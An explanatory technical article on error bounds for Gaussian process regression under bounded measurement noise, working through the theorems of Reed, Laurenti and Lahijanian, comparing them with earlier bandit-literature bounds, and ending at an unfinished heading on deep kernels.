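# Error bounds for Gaussian process regression under bounded noise: the work of Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian

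## The regression problem and the earlier error bounds

Gaussian process regression estimates an unknown function from noisy measurements. At every input it gives a predicted value and a variance, which is small near the measurements and larger far from them. Engineers use the method to learn models of vehicles, robots and other physical systems. Where safety depends on the model, they also need a limit on how wrong its predictions can be. In *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2024) ask what that limit is when the measurement error never exceeds a known size. AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, published the paper in April 2025.

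Robert Reed and Morteza Lahijanian work at the University of Colorado Boulder, and Luca Laurenti works at the Delft Center for Systems and Control. According to his TU Delft profile page, *Dr. L. (Luca) Laurenti*, his research is aimed at making data-driven systems provably robust in a changing and uncertain world. In his grant abstract, published in TU Delft's *NWO ENW-M grant for Luca Laurenti*, he describes the goal as AI techniques that are "provably safe and beneficial", for uses such as self-driving cars.

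### The model and the prediction

Each measurement has the form y = f(x) + v, where the input x is a list of numbers, f is a fixed but unknown function, and v is noise. The user knows that |v| ≤ σ_v and that the noise averages zero, but not how it is distributed between −σ_v and σ_v. Reed and colleagues defend the hard limit by arguing that engineers usually filter outliers from their measurements and that no physical system travels an infinite distance in one time step.

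Given m inputs x₁, …, x_m and their measured outputs, the predictive mean and variance at a new input x are

μ_D(x) = k_xᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ Y

σ_D²(x) = κ(x, x) − k_xᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ k_x

The subscript D stands for the data, and Y is the column of measured outputs. The kernel κ takes two inputs and has a high value where f should behave similarly at both. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2l²), which falls from 1 towards 0 as the inputs move apart, at a rate that depends on the length l. K is the m-by-m matrix of the values κ(x_i, x_j), k_x is the column of the values κ(x_i, x), and I is the identity matrix. The user chooses the noise parameter σ_n, which need not equal the true noise level. The prediction is W_x Y, a weighted sum of the measured outputs, where the row W_x = k_xᵀ(K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ contains the weights.

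The effect of σ_n is easiest to see at an isolated sample, one so far from the others that the kernel between them is practically zero. If κ(x, x) = 1, the sample's weight is 1/(1 + σ_n²) and the variance there, σ_D², is σ_n²/(1 + σ_n²). With σ_n = 0.1, the prediction follows the measurement almost exactly and σ_D is about 0.10. With σ_n² = 1.02, the weight is about one half and σ_D is 0.71 (own calculation). Several of the earlier bounds are multiples of σ_D, so this difference affects them directly.

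### Why the usual interval is not enough

If f were a random draw from a Gaussian process with kernel κ and the noise were Gaussian with standard deviation σ_n, then f(x), given the data, would be normally distributed with mean μ_D(x) and variance σ_D²(x). The interval μ_D(x) ± 1.96 σ_D(x) would then contain f(x) with 95% probability. This Bayesian probability describes a belief about f and is only as reliable as the prior and the noise model.

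In a safety problem, f is one fixed function, the actual behaviour of the machine, and only the noise is random. Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, explain that a controller with guarantees needs a frequentist statement that, for this fixed f, the interval contains f(x) with probability at least 1 − δ over the noise in the data. The two formulas do not ensure this. The variance does not depend on Y, so the interval does not widen when measured outputs are far from the prediction.

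The formulas can still be used to compute a prediction, but an assumption that limits how complicated f can be replaces the Bayesian prior.

### The kernel norm and the constant B

Every kernel has a space of functions attached to it, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS). The members are weighted sums of kernel functions, f(x) = Σ α_i κ(x, x_i), together with the limits of such sums. The squared RKHS norm of a finite sum is

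‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j α_i α_j κ(x_i, x_j)

and it measures the complexity of f relative to the kernel. A function that changes sharply between two inputs which the kernel treats as similar has a large norm. Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, give the smallest squared norm of any function that takes the values z at the sampled inputs as zᵀK⁻¹z. Take two inputs with a kernel value of 0.99 between them, and of 1 between each and itself. A function that equals 1 at both can have a norm of about 1.0, while a function that equals 1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of at least 14.1 (own calculation).

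All the bounds below assume that f belongs to the RKHS and that ‖f‖ ≤ B for a known B. For the squared exponential kernel, membership in the RKHS restricts f very little, because functions in this space come arbitrarily close to any continuous function on a closed and bounded region. The restriction comes from B, and Fiedler and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to find a value that is large enough but not needlessly large. The assumption implies that |f(x)| ≤ B√κ(x, x) at every x before any measurements are taken, which makes this inequality a useful baseline.

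This assumption is not a weaker form of the Bayesian one, because the prior would almost surely never produce a function that satisfies the bound B. Srinivas, Krause and colleagues (2009) point out in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting* that a random draw from the Gaussian process has an infinite RKHS norm with probability one, because such draws are rougher than the functions in the space.

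### Bounded noise as sub-Gaussian noise

Most of the earlier probabilistic results cover sub-Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are at most about as likely as those of a Gaussian of a given width R. The exact condition is

E[exp(λv)] ≤ exp(λ²R²/2) for every real number λ

where E denotes the average over the noise. Zero-mean noise between −σ_v and σ_v satisfies it with R = σ_v, by a standard argument. The exponential curve is convex, so between the two limits it lies below the straight line that joins its end points. Averaging that line over zero-mean noise gives E[exp(λv)] ≤ cosh(λσ_v), and a term-by-term comparison of the power series shows that cosh(λσ_v) ≤ exp(λ²σ_v²/2).

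Without more knowledge of the distribution, R cannot be any smaller, because noise that takes the values σ_v and −σ_v with equal probability has variance σ_v², and R² is never less than the variance. Gaussian noise with standard deviation R is unbounded but satisfies the same condition, so a theorem that uses only R must hold for it too.

### Bounds from the bandit literature

The early bounds came from work on bandit problems, in which an algorithm repeatedly chooses an input, sees a noisy reward and tries to find the input with the highest reward. Srinivas and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, for all inputs and all sample counts m at once,

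|μ_D(x) − f(x)| ≤ √(2B² + 300 γ ln³((m + 1)/δ)) · σ_D(x)

Their theorem requires uniformly bounded noise and sets σ_n equal to the bound. Reed and colleagues restate it for sub-Gaussian noise, a broader class than the original theorem covers. Here γ is the maximum information gain for m + 1 samples, which is the largest value of ½ ln det(I + σ_n⁻²K) over all choices of m + 1 inputs. It measures how much one could learn about f from the best-placed samples. Finding the maximum is NP-hard, so users replace γ with an upper estimate. They can get one by choosing inputs greedily and multiplying the resulting information gain by 1/(1 − 1/e), or about 1.58.

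The constants are very large. With B = 10, a noise limit of 0.1, 100 samples, δ = 0.05 and κ(x, x) = 1, taking every sample at the same point gives an information gain of about 4.6. So γ is at least 4.6, and the factor multiplying σ_D is at least 780. At an isolated sample the bound is then about 78, whereas B alone guarantees that f never exceeds 10 in size (own calculation). Large constants matter little to bandit theorists, who study how fast losses grow with the number of rounds, but they make the bound useless to an engineer who needs a number.

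Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017), in *On Kernelized Multi-armed Bandits*, removed the factor of 300 and the cubed logarithm. For R-sub-Gaussian noise they proved

|μ_D(x) − f(x)| ≤ (B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)))) · σ_D(x)

again for all inputs and rounds at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The regression has to use σ_n² = 1 + 2/m, where m is the total number of rounds. The 1 comes from the inequality with which they control the accumulated noise, and the 2/m keeps a matrix in the proof invertible.

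Reed and colleagues criticise both the information gain and the forced noise parameter. When the noise is small relative to B, the noise parameter loosens the bound more. In the example above, even γ = 50 would add only about 1 to a factor of 10. But setting σ_n² = 1.02 raises σ_D at an isolated sample from 0.10 to 0.71, which makes the bound there more than 7, even though the noise never exceeds 0.1 (own calculation).

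Abbasi-Yadkori (2012), in *Online Learning for Linearly Parametrized Control Problems*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, had earlier left σ_n free. As Reed and colleagues restate the theorem, the factor in front of σ_D is

B + (R/σ_n) √(2 ln(1/δ) + (m − 1)L²/σ_n²)

where L is the largest value of the kernel. The freedom is worth little, since σ_n stands in two denominators. With the numbers above and L = 1, the factor is 11 at σ_n² = 1.02 and about 2,500 at σ_n = 0.02 (own calculation). Reed and colleagues tried several values and got the smallest bounds from this theorem at σ_n² = 1 + 2/m, the setting that Chowdhury and Gopalan prescribe.

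Control engineers reacted to such numbers by not using them. Fiedler and colleagues list a series of papers that put a hand-picked constant in front of σ_D instead, which voids the safety guarantees derived from the theorems. Their own remedy replaces γ with a determinant computed from the inputs actually sampled, so that no one has to estimate a maximum:

|μ_D(x) − f(x)| ≤ (B + R√(ln det(K + λ̄I) + 2 ln(1/δ))) · σ_D(x)

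Here λ̄ is the larger of 1 and σ_n². They state the result for every positive σ_n. It follows from Chowdhury and Gopalan's argument when σ_n² is at least 1, but fails as printed for small values. One counterexample has f equal to zero, a single sample with κ(x, x) = 1, and noise that is R or −R with equal probability. With σ_n = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the error at that input is always 0.99R, but the formula allows only 0.26R (own calculation). Small values of σ_n would shrink σ_D, so the theorem does not lift the restriction where lifting it would be useful.

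### Deterministic bounds

If the noise has a hard limit, a bound can hold for every possible noise sequence, with no δ. Hashimoto, Saoud and colleagues (2020), in *Learning-based Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems*, found one inside the proof by Srinivas and colleagues. They wanted to turn a partly unknown control system into a finite model with guaranteed behaviour, and a guarantee with a failure probability did not fit that purpose. Their bound is

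|μ_D(x) − f(x)| ≤ √(B² − Yᵀ(K + σ_v² I)⁻¹Y + m) · σ_D(x)

with σ_n = σ_v. The m under the root has a simple origin. The squared distance between μ_D and f, in a norm adapted to the data, equals ‖f‖² − Yᵀ(K + σ_n² I)⁻¹Y plus the sum of the squared noise values divided by σ_n². When σ_n = σ_v, each sample adds at most 1 to that sum. The bound thus treats every measurement as if it had the largest possible error, although noise spread evenly between the limits would add only a third as much on average. The same identity shows why a smaller σ_n does not help much here: the term m becomes mσ_v²/σ_n², or 100m when σ_n is a tenth of σ_v (own derivation). Reed and colleagues find the bound generally tighter than the older probabilistic ones but wasteful when σ_v is large.

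Maddalena and colleagues avoid the sample count. They compare the regression with the interpolant, the function of smallest norm that passes exactly through the data points. In the notation used here, their bound is the sum of three terms:

- P(x) √(B² + Δ − YᵀK⁻¹Y), where P(x) is σ_D(x) computed with σ_n = 0. This limits the error that an interpolant of noise-free data would make.
- σ_v times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of K⁻¹k_x, the most that the noise can shift the interpolant.
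- |Yᵀ(K + σ_n⁻²K²)⁻¹k_x|, the gap between the interpolant and the regression.

Δ is the maximum of 2YᵀK⁻¹v − vᵀK⁻¹v over all noise vectors v within the limits, and it corrects for the noise in Y. Reed and colleagues print the quadratic term with a plus sign, which makes Δ larger than in the original. In a one-dimensional test with 100 samples, Maddalena and colleagues got an envelope roughly half as thick on average as that of Hashimoto and colleagues.

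All three terms contain K⁻¹ or its equivalent, so K must be invertible, which requires a strictly positive definite kernel and no repeated inputs. The squared exponential kernel is strictly positive definite, but Reed and colleagues object that its matrix can be so close to singular that a computer inverts it inaccurately. Deep kernels, which apply an ordinary kernel to the outputs of a trained neural network, are not always strictly positive definite. If the network maps two different inputs to the same output, K has two identical rows and no inverse.

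### What the sub-Gaussian bounds pay for

The bandit bounds are loose partly because they are general. Chowdhury and Gopalan's theorem allows unbounded noise, and noise whose distribution depends on earlier measurements. It also allows an algorithm to choose each input after seeing all previous outputs. The bound is uniform, meaning that one probability statement covers every input at once, whereas a pointwise guarantee covers each input separately. Someone with a fixed data set and independent, bounded noise needs little of this generality but still gets the looser bound.

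A second result by Fiedler and colleagues shows how much the description of the noise matters. It assumes independent noise, allows any σ_n, and bounds the error at all inputs at once by

B σ_D(x) + R ‖W_x‖ √(m + 2√(m ln(1/δ)) + 2 ln(1/δ))

where ‖W_x‖ is the length of the weight vector. The long root limits the length of the whole noise vector, which is how the result covers every x. For 100 samples and δ = 0.05 it equals 11.9. But if no noise value exceeds σ_v, the length of the noise vector is never more than σ_v√m, which puts 10 in place of 11.9, with certainty instead of 95% probability (own calculation). The theorem is correct, and for bounded noise it is still worse than an elementary inequality, because R = σ_v is all that it uses of the hard limit.

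## Deriving the bounds for bounded noise

The prediction W_x Y contains both the true values and the noise. Let f_X be the column of true values f(x₁), …, f(x_m) and v the column of noise values, so that Y = f_X + v. Then

|μ_D(x) − f(x)| = |W_x f_X + W_x v − f(x)| ≤ |W_x f_X − f(x)| + |W_x v|

The first term on the right is the error that the regression would make with noise-free measurements, since m samples do not determine the value of f at x. The second is how much the noise changes the prediction. Reed and colleagues bound each term separately, whereas most earlier bounds multiply σ_D by a single factor that covers both.

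### The error without noise

Lemma 3 of the paper deals with the first term and extends the argument of Hashimoto and colleagues. Write G for (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ and ⟨g, h⟩ for the inner product of the RKHS, the one for which ⟨g, g⟩ = ‖g‖². The proof replaces it with

{g, h} = ⟨g, h⟩ − g_Xᵀ G h_X

which subtracts the part that the samples already account for. In an RKHS, the inner product of f with the kernel function κ(x, ·) is simply f(x). Therefore

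{f, κ(x, ·)} = f(x) − f_Xᵀ G k_x = f(x) − W_x f_X

{κ(x, ·), κ(x, ·)} = κ(x, x) − k_xᵀ G k_x = σ_D²(x)

The first line is the noise-free error and the second is the variance from the regression formulas. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, {g, h}² ≤ {g, g}{h, h}, connects them:

|W_x f_X − f(x)| ≤ σ_D(x) √(‖f‖² − f_Xᵀ G f_X) ≤ σ_D(x) √(B² − c*)

for any number c* that does not exceed f_Xᵀ G f_X.

The inequality requires that {g, g} is never negative. Reed and colleagues derive this from a comparison with K⁻¹ (their appendix prints K by mistake), but K⁻¹ does not exist for some of the kernels they want to allow. The lemma still holds for those kernels, because f_Xᵀ G f_X is the minimum of ‖g‖² + σ_n⁻² Σ (f(x_i) − g(x_i))² over all functions g in the space. Setting g = f gives ‖f‖², so f_Xᵀ G f_X is at most ‖f‖² for every kernel (own derivation).

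### The constant c*

Nobody knows f_X, but each true value lies within σ_v of its measured output. The smallest value that f_Xᵀ G f_X could have is therefore

c* = min (Y − v)ᵀ G (Y − v) over all v with |v_i| ≤ σ_v for every i

Since G is positive definite, this is a convex quadratic program, so every local minimum is also the global one. It has one variable per measurement and does not involve x, so a single solution serves all predictions from the same data. Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026) point out a drawback in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*: the program has to be solved again whenever the data change. Setting c* = 0 avoids the program and is valid because the quadratic form defined by G is never negative.

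The gain from c* depends on how large the outputs are. With B = 10, σ_v = 0.1, σ_n = 0.02 and one isolated sample with κ(x, x) = 1 and a measured output of 6, c* is 34.8, and √(B² − c*) falls from 10 to 8.07. A function needs part of its allowed norm to reach about 6 at the sample, which leaves less for other inputs. If c* exceeds B², then no permitted function with permitted noise could have produced the data, and B or σ_v must be wrong. A solver that stops early returns a value slightly above the minimum, which makes the bound too small. Using a lower estimate of c* from the dual problem keeps the bound valid (own calculation and deductions).

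With c* = 0, Lemma 3 is not the best possible result. Vakili, Bouziani and colleagues (2021) proved in *Optimal Order Simple Regret for Gaussian Process Bandits* that σ_D²(x) equals σ_n²‖W_x‖₂² plus the largest squared noise-free error of any function with norm at most 1, where ‖W_x‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weight vector. The largest noise-free error for norm B is therefore B√(σ_D² − σ_n²‖W_x‖₂²), which Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) use as the first term of their bound in *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*. This expression does not use the measured outputs, so Lemma 3 can still give a smaller bound when c* is large.

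### Averaging the noise

For the second term, Theorem 1 relies on Hoeffding's inequality. If S is a sum of independent random terms, and the i-th term always lies between a_i and b_i, then

P(|S − E[S]| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−2t² / Σ (b_i − a_i)²)

In W_x v, the i-th term is a weight times a noise value. It averages zero and stays within an interval of width 2σ_v|W_i|, where W_i is the i-th entry of W_x. The sum in the denominator is then 4σ_v²‖W_x‖₂². Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for t gives the theorem. At each x, with probability at least 1 − δ,

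|μ_D(x) − f(x)| ≤ σ_D(x) √(B² − c*) + σ_v ‖W_x‖₂ √(2 ln(2/δ))

At δ = 0.05, the last square root is 2.72, while the corresponding factor in the uniform bound of Fiedler and colleagues is 11.9 for 100 samples. Theorem 1 has the smaller factor because it limits only the component of the noise vector along the weights for one x. Although c* depends on the noisy outputs, the bound remains valid because Lemma 3 holds for every noise vector within the limits.

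Despite the paper's title, this term depends little on the noise having a hard limit. Zero-mean bounded noise is sub-Gaussian with R = σ_v. Because the moment generating function of a sum of independent values is the product of their moment generating functions, W_x v is also sub-Gaussian, with width σ_v‖W_x‖₂. Hoeffding's estimate follows from this alone, so Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_v would give the same term, at least when c* = 0. Teutsch and colleagues prove the same noise term for any independent sub-Gaussian noise and refer to Theorem 1 for the bounded case.

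Vakili and colleagues had in fact used the same split in 2021, in work that Reed and colleagues do not cite. For sub-Gaussian noise and a single x, they bound the error on each side, with probability at least 1 − δ, by

(B + (R/σ_n) √(2 ln(1/δ))) · σ_D(x)

Theorem 1 improves on the older bound by adding c* and by keeping ‖W_x‖₂ in place of σ_D/σ_n. These two quantities are often nearly equal close to the data, but far from it the weights approach zero while σ_D returns to its prior value. With σ_v = 0.1, σ_n = 0.02 and a total failure probability of 0.05, the older noise term rises to 13.6 far from the data, while the new one falls to zero (own calculation).

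So the advantage over the bandit bounds comes mainly from fixing x and the data in advance. Reed and colleagues themselves give two reasons for it, the restriction to bounded noise and the richer use of the kernel. The second is sound, but the first matters mostly for c* and for the deterministic theorem. A probabilistic bound that uses the hard limit properly also needs the variance. If it is at most s², Bernstein's inequality lets Teutsch and colleagues replace the noise term with

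⅔ ln(2/δ) σ_v max|W_i| + s ‖W_x‖₂ √(2 ln(2/δ))

which is smaller when s is well below σ_v and no single weight dominates.

### The worst case

A guarantee without δ has to allow for the least favourable noise. That is noise at its limit everywhere, with v_i = σ_v where the weight is positive and v_i = −σ_v where it is negative. All the contributions then add up, and Theorem 2 is

|μ_D(x) − f(x)| ≤ σ_D(x) √(B² − c*) + σ_v ‖W_x‖₁

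where ‖W_x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. (The printed proof gives the sign of a negative weight as 0 instead of −1, but the formula is right.) One bound of this kind covers all inputs together, since it involves no probability.

Either theorem can give the smaller bound. If k samples contribute to the prediction with equal weights w, the noise term is σ_v w √k · √(2 ln(2/δ)) in Theorem 1 and σ_v w k in Theorem 2. The first is smaller only when k exceeds 2 ln(2/δ), which is 7.4 at δ = 0.05 and 15.2 at δ = 0.001. At an isolated sample, the prediction depends almost entirely on a single weight close to 1, so at δ = 0.05 the noise term is about 2.72σ_v in Theorem 1 and σ_v in Theorem 2. A user can take the smaller bound at each input without increasing the failure probability, because Theorem 2 always holds (own derivation).

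### One hundred measurements at one input

Suppose someone measures f 100 times at a single input, with κ = 1, B = 10, σ_v = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, and wants a bound at that same input. Every entry of K is 1, so each weight is 1/(100 + σ_n²) and σ_D² = σ_n²/(100 + σ_n²). With σ_n = 0.02, the weights are almost exactly 0.01, ‖W_x‖₂ is 0.1, ‖W_x‖₁ is 1 and σ_D is 0.002. With c* = 0, the bounds are as follows (own calculation):

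| Bound | σ_n | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem 1 | 0.02 | 0.020 + 0.027 = 0.047 |
| Theorem 2 | 0.02 | 0.020 + 0.100 = 0.120 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues | 0.10 | at most 0.141 |
| Chowdhury and Gopalan | 1.01 | 1.005 + 0.036 = 1.04 |

The bound from Theorem 1 is less than half the noise limit because independent errors partly cancel. The bound from Theorem 2 can't rely on this cancellation, since all 100 readings might be too high by 0.1, which would make the prediction too high by 0.1 as well.

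Chowdhury and Gopalan's bound is 22 times as large as Theorem 1's, even with the smallest possible information gain, 2.3. This is again because the noise parameter it requires raises σ_D, here from 0.002 to 0.10. The product of σ_D and B = 10 accounts for nearly the whole bound.

The bound in Theorem 1 is still loose. Its first term is 0.020, far above the true noise-free error, which is at most 0.00004. The sharper term of Teutsch and colleagues equals 0.00004 and would reduce the total to 0.027, the interval that Hoeffding's inequality gives for an average of 100 readings. If the noise is uniform between the limits and the user knows its variance, the Bernstein version reduces the noise term further, to 0.018. The average of 100 such readings stays within about 0.011 of the truth 95% of the time (own calculation).

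### Why a free σ_n matters

Neither proof assumes a relation between σ_n and the noise, so both theorems hold for any positive σ_n. Reed and colleagues recommend values well below σ_v to shrink σ_D, or above σ_v when the noise is so small that inverting K + σ_n² I becomes unstable. In their test with 20 samples of x sin(x) and noise below 0.5, the deterministic bound was best with σ_n between a tenth and a fifth of σ_v.

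A smaller σ_n also makes the prediction follow the noise more closely. Suppose two samples have a kernel value of 0.99 between them under the squared exponential kernel, and the prediction is made one equal step further along the same line. As σ_n approaches zero, the weights approach −0.98 and 1.96, so the noise can move the prediction by up to 2.9σ_v. At σ_n = 0.1, the weights are −0.25 and 1.22, and the noise can move it by only up to 1.5σ_v. But this increase in σ_n also raises Bσ_D from 0.28 to 1.65 when B = 10. The small σ_n is therefore clearly better when σ_v = 0.1, but would not be with a much smaller B or much larger noise (own calculation).

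*Streaming kernel regression with provably adaptive mean, variance, and regularization* (2017) already allowed freedom in σ_n, with a bound for sub-Gaussian noise in which the regularization need not equal the noise variance. Lahr and colleagues also prove a version of Hashimoto and colleagues' bound with a free σ_n, in which mσ_v²/σ_n² replaces m. In the 100-measurement example with σ_n = 0.02, that version gives 0.102, slightly less than Theorem 2. Away from the data, where the kernel to every sample is practically zero, it gives 51, while Theorem 2 gives 10, the value that B guarantees without any data (own calculation). Lahr and colleagues explain that, in general, adding two separate worst cases makes the bound looser, but the sum stays finite as σ_n goes to zero.

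### Whether the noise term vanishes with more data

Reed and colleagues state that the noise term of Theorem 1 tends to zero as m grows. Their appendix supports this with an informal argument about the eigenvalues of K, but a few lines of algebra settle the matter. Teutsch and colleagues expand the squared RKHS norm of the difference between κ(x, ·) and the weighted sum of the kernel functions at the samples:

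‖κ(x, ·) − Σ W_i κ(x_i, ·)‖² = κ(x, x) − 2W_x k_x + W_x K W_xᵀ = σ_D²(x) − σ_n²‖W_x‖₂²

The last step uses W_x(K + σ_n² I) = k_xᵀ. A squared norm is never negative, so σ_n‖W_x‖₂ ≤ σ_D(x), and the noise term is at most (σ_v/σ_n) √(2 ln(2/δ)) · σ_D(x). For a fixed σ_n, the noise term goes to zero wherever σ_D(x) does.

That condition is missing from the paper's statement. If all the new measurements are far from x, σ_D(x) does not shrink, and an isolated sample at x keeps its weight of nearly 1 however large m becomes. With repeated measurements at x, the bound of Theorem 1 in the example falls as 0.47/√m, whereas the bound of Theorem 2 levels off at σ_v (own derivation).

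### Noise that breaks the premises

Hoeffding's inequality requires independent noise values. Suppose a sensor has an offset of +0.1 or −0.1, each equally likely, and keeps it for all 100 measurements. Each noise value is within the limit and averages zero over the possible offsets, yet the prediction is always wrong by about 0.1. The 95% bound of 0.047 then fails every time, while the 0.120 bound of Theorem 2 holds (own calculation). A filter that smooths neighbouring readings can cause a milder form of the problem, because it makes their errors dependent. Teutsch and colleagues extend the probabilistic bound to correlated noise by including a matrix that describes the correlations in the noise term. For the constant offset, their noise term is 0.27, which exceeds the worst-case bound.

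Reed and colleagues assume that the noise values all have the same distribution, but independence, zero mean and the common bound are enough.

Reed and colleagues assume that the noise has zero mean, and call this harmless because one can add a constant to f. If the noise has mean b, then Y = (f + b) + (v − b), where v − b has zero mean and lies in an interval of the same width. But Theorem 1 then bounds the distance from the prediction to f + b, not to f. In the example, noise with mean 0.08 leaves the prediction about 0.08 from f, well outside the bound. If b is known, as Teutsch and colleagues assume, one can subtract it from the outputs. Otherwise, no number of measurements can separate it from f, and the prediction is wrong by b when the noise is only in the sensor. When the noise is part of the motion being modelled, as with a vehicle that moves from x to f(x) + v, including b in the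 prediction does no harm, provided that later calculations use v − b as the noise.

The shift also conflicts with the assumption on the norm. On any set of inputs with an interior, the RKHS of the squared exponential kernel contains no constant function except zero. *Determinantal Point Processes Implicitly Regularize Semi-parametric Regression Problems* (2020) restates this known result, and *Reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, polynomials and the classical moment problems* (2021) extends it to a much larger class of kernels. So if f is in the space, f + b is not, and no finite B bounds its norm. Adding a constant a² to the kernel gives a space that contains f + b, with norm at most √(B² + b²/a²), but the user then needs a limit on |b| (own derivation).

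The third premise is that the weights do not depend on the noise. They are functions of the inputs, the kernel and σ_n, so all three must be chosen without using the measured outputs. Using the outputs to fit the kernel or pick the best σ_n violates this premise. If σ_n is picked from a fixed list of ten candidates, giving each a failure probability of δ/10 restores the guarantee but raises the factor from 2.72 to 3.46 (own calculation).

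Inputs chosen one after another are harder to handle. Reed and colleagues assume a fixed data set and suggest that the bounds can also be used as data arrive if the new noise is independent of the past. That is not enough for the Hoeffding step, because the later weights can still depend on the earlier noise. When a robot records one continuous run, for example, each state it reaches includes the latest noise and becomes the next input. The experiments by Reed and colleagues avoid this by simulating single steps from random starting points. Vakili and colleagues explicitly assume that the inputs do not depend on the noise, and leave open whether such a small factor is possible without this assumption. *Near-Optimal Regret Bounds for UCB-Style Gaussian Process Bandits via Data Thinning* (2026) still uses the wider interval, which includes the information gain, for inputs that depend on the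 noise.

Theorem 2 requires none of the three premises. It holds for biased, correlated or adversarial noise, for inputs chosen in any order, and for a σ_n chosen afterwards, as long as no noise value exceeds σ_v and ‖f‖ ≤ B for the kernel used.

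## How tight the bounds are

Reed and colleagues tested the bounds on four simulated systems: a linear and a nonlinear system with two state variables each, a car model with three, and another car model with five. The unknown function gives the next state, so each state variable is a separate output with its own regression. The noise was uniform between −0.1 and 0.1 (−0.2 and 0.2 for the five-variable car model), δ was 0.05, and they used between 100 and 400 measurements. They computed the actual error and each bound at 10,000 test points, summed each over the outputs, and averaged over the points. A value of 0.57 for a system with two outputs means an average of about 0.29 per output.

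The table gives results for the two new theorems with σ_n = σ_v/5. The columns for the other bounds use the noise parameters that suit those bounds. The true error is the error of the prediction used in Theorems 1 and 2.

| System and kernel | True error | Theorem 1 | Theorem 2 | Hashimoto | Abbasi-Yadkori | Chowdhury and Gopalan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2D linear, ordinary | 0.06 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 1.45 | 5.72 | 7.53 |
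| 2D linear, deep | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 2.72 | 3.66 |
| 2D nonlinear, ordinary | 0.09 | 0.94 | 1.23 | 1.68 | 7.47 | 9.29 |
| 2D nonlinear, deep | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 3.79 | 4.75 |
| 3D car, ordinary | 0.10 | 1.13 | 1.96 | 2.34 | 9.61 | 13.67 |
| 3D car, deep | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 2.82 | 4.32 |
| 5D car, ordinary | 0.51 | 5.60 | 10.33 | 11.7 | 14.0 | 22.63 |
| 5D car, deep | 0.06 | 0.46 | 1.48 | 1.54 | 4.34 | 6.82 |

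Theorem 1 gives the smallest bound in every row. Reed and colleagues describe it as at least an order of magnitude smaller than the earlier probabilistic bounds. This is true for the bound of Srinivas and colleagues, which is 350 for the linear system with an ordinary kernel, although B alone gives a bound of 20 if κ(x, x) = 1. The claim is too strong for Abbasi-Yadkori's bound with an ordinary kernel, which is 10 times as large as Theorem 1's for the linear system, but about 8 times as large for the next two systems and 2.5 times as large for the 5D car (own calculation).

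Theorem 2 has a smaller advantage over the bound of Hashimoto and colleagues, between 12% and 41% with an ordinary kernel and between 4% and 26% with a deep one. The exception is the 5D car with an ordinary kernel and σ_n = σ_v/10, where Theorem 2 gives a looser bound, 13.0 against 11.7. The 250 measurements lie far apart in five dimensions, and a small σ_n then makes the weights large. Since Theorems 1 and 2 share their first term, the difference between them comes only from the noise terms, and it grows from 4.7 to 6.8 when σ_n is halved (own calculation). The prediction error also grows, from 0.30 at σ_n = σ_v to 0.51 at σ_v/5 and 0.68 at σ_v/10, although Reed and colleagues write that changing σ_n does not affect accuracy significantly.

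Even the bounds from Theorem 1 are 4 to 11 times the true error. That ratio exaggerates how loose they are, because a bound must hold for every function with norm up to B, and most such functions are far less smooth than a linear one. The large margin also makes the simulations a weak test of the confidence level. Reed and colleagues report that the bounds held as often as promised, but they would probably have held at a much stricter δ too.

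### The logarithm in Abbasi-Yadkori's bound

Part of the gap between Theorem 1 and Abbasi-Yadkori's bound comes from the version of that bound used in the comparison. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, derive from the same thesis the factor

B + (R/σ_n) √(ln det(I + σ_n⁻²K) + 2 ln(1/δ))

(One of their formulas doubles the log-determinant, but the next line has the form given here.) Reed and colleagues use (m − 1)L²/σ_n² in place of the log-determinant.

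The log-determinant is the sum of ln(1 + λ_i/σ_n²) over the eigenvalues λ_i of K. Because ln(1 + u) ≤ u, it is at most the sum of λ_i/σ_n², which equals m/σ_n² when κ(x, x) = 1. The version in the comparison is close to the bound that results from this step, which is much looser when σ_n is small. For 100 measurements and σ_n = 0.02, m/σ_n² is 250,000, while the log-determinant can't exceed 782 wherever the inputs lie. With B = 10 and R = 0.1, the factor in front of σ_D is then at most 150 with the log-determinant and about 2,500 with m/σ_n² (own calculation).

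In the earlier example of 100 measurements at one input, the usual form of the 2012 bound gives 0.063 at σ_n = 0.02. Reed and colleagues' version gives 5.0 at the same σ_n, and 1.1 at σ_n² = 1.02. Theorem 1 gives 0.047 (own calculation). In this example, the usual form is therefore about a third larger than the bound in Theorem 1, but it also covers all inputs at once and allows an algorithm to choose inputs based on earlier results.

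In an appendix, Reed and colleagues report that Abbasi-Yadkori's bound for the linear system rises from 5.72 to 44.7 when σ_n falls to σ_v/5, and to 101 when it falls to σ_v/10. Much of that rise comes from the missing logarithm. With the logarithm, a small σ_n can tighten the bound, as it does for Theorem 1, so the thesis can give a bound below 5.72. At σ_n² = 1.02, restoring the logarithm would change little because B makes up most of the factor.

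The 2024 paper by Fiedler and colleagues also restates the 2021 determinant bound with a factor of 1/σ_n that the original lacked. With this factor, the earlier counterexample with small σ_n no longer applies, and for σ_n below 1 the bound is identical to Abbasi-Yadkori's.

### What a deep kernel changes

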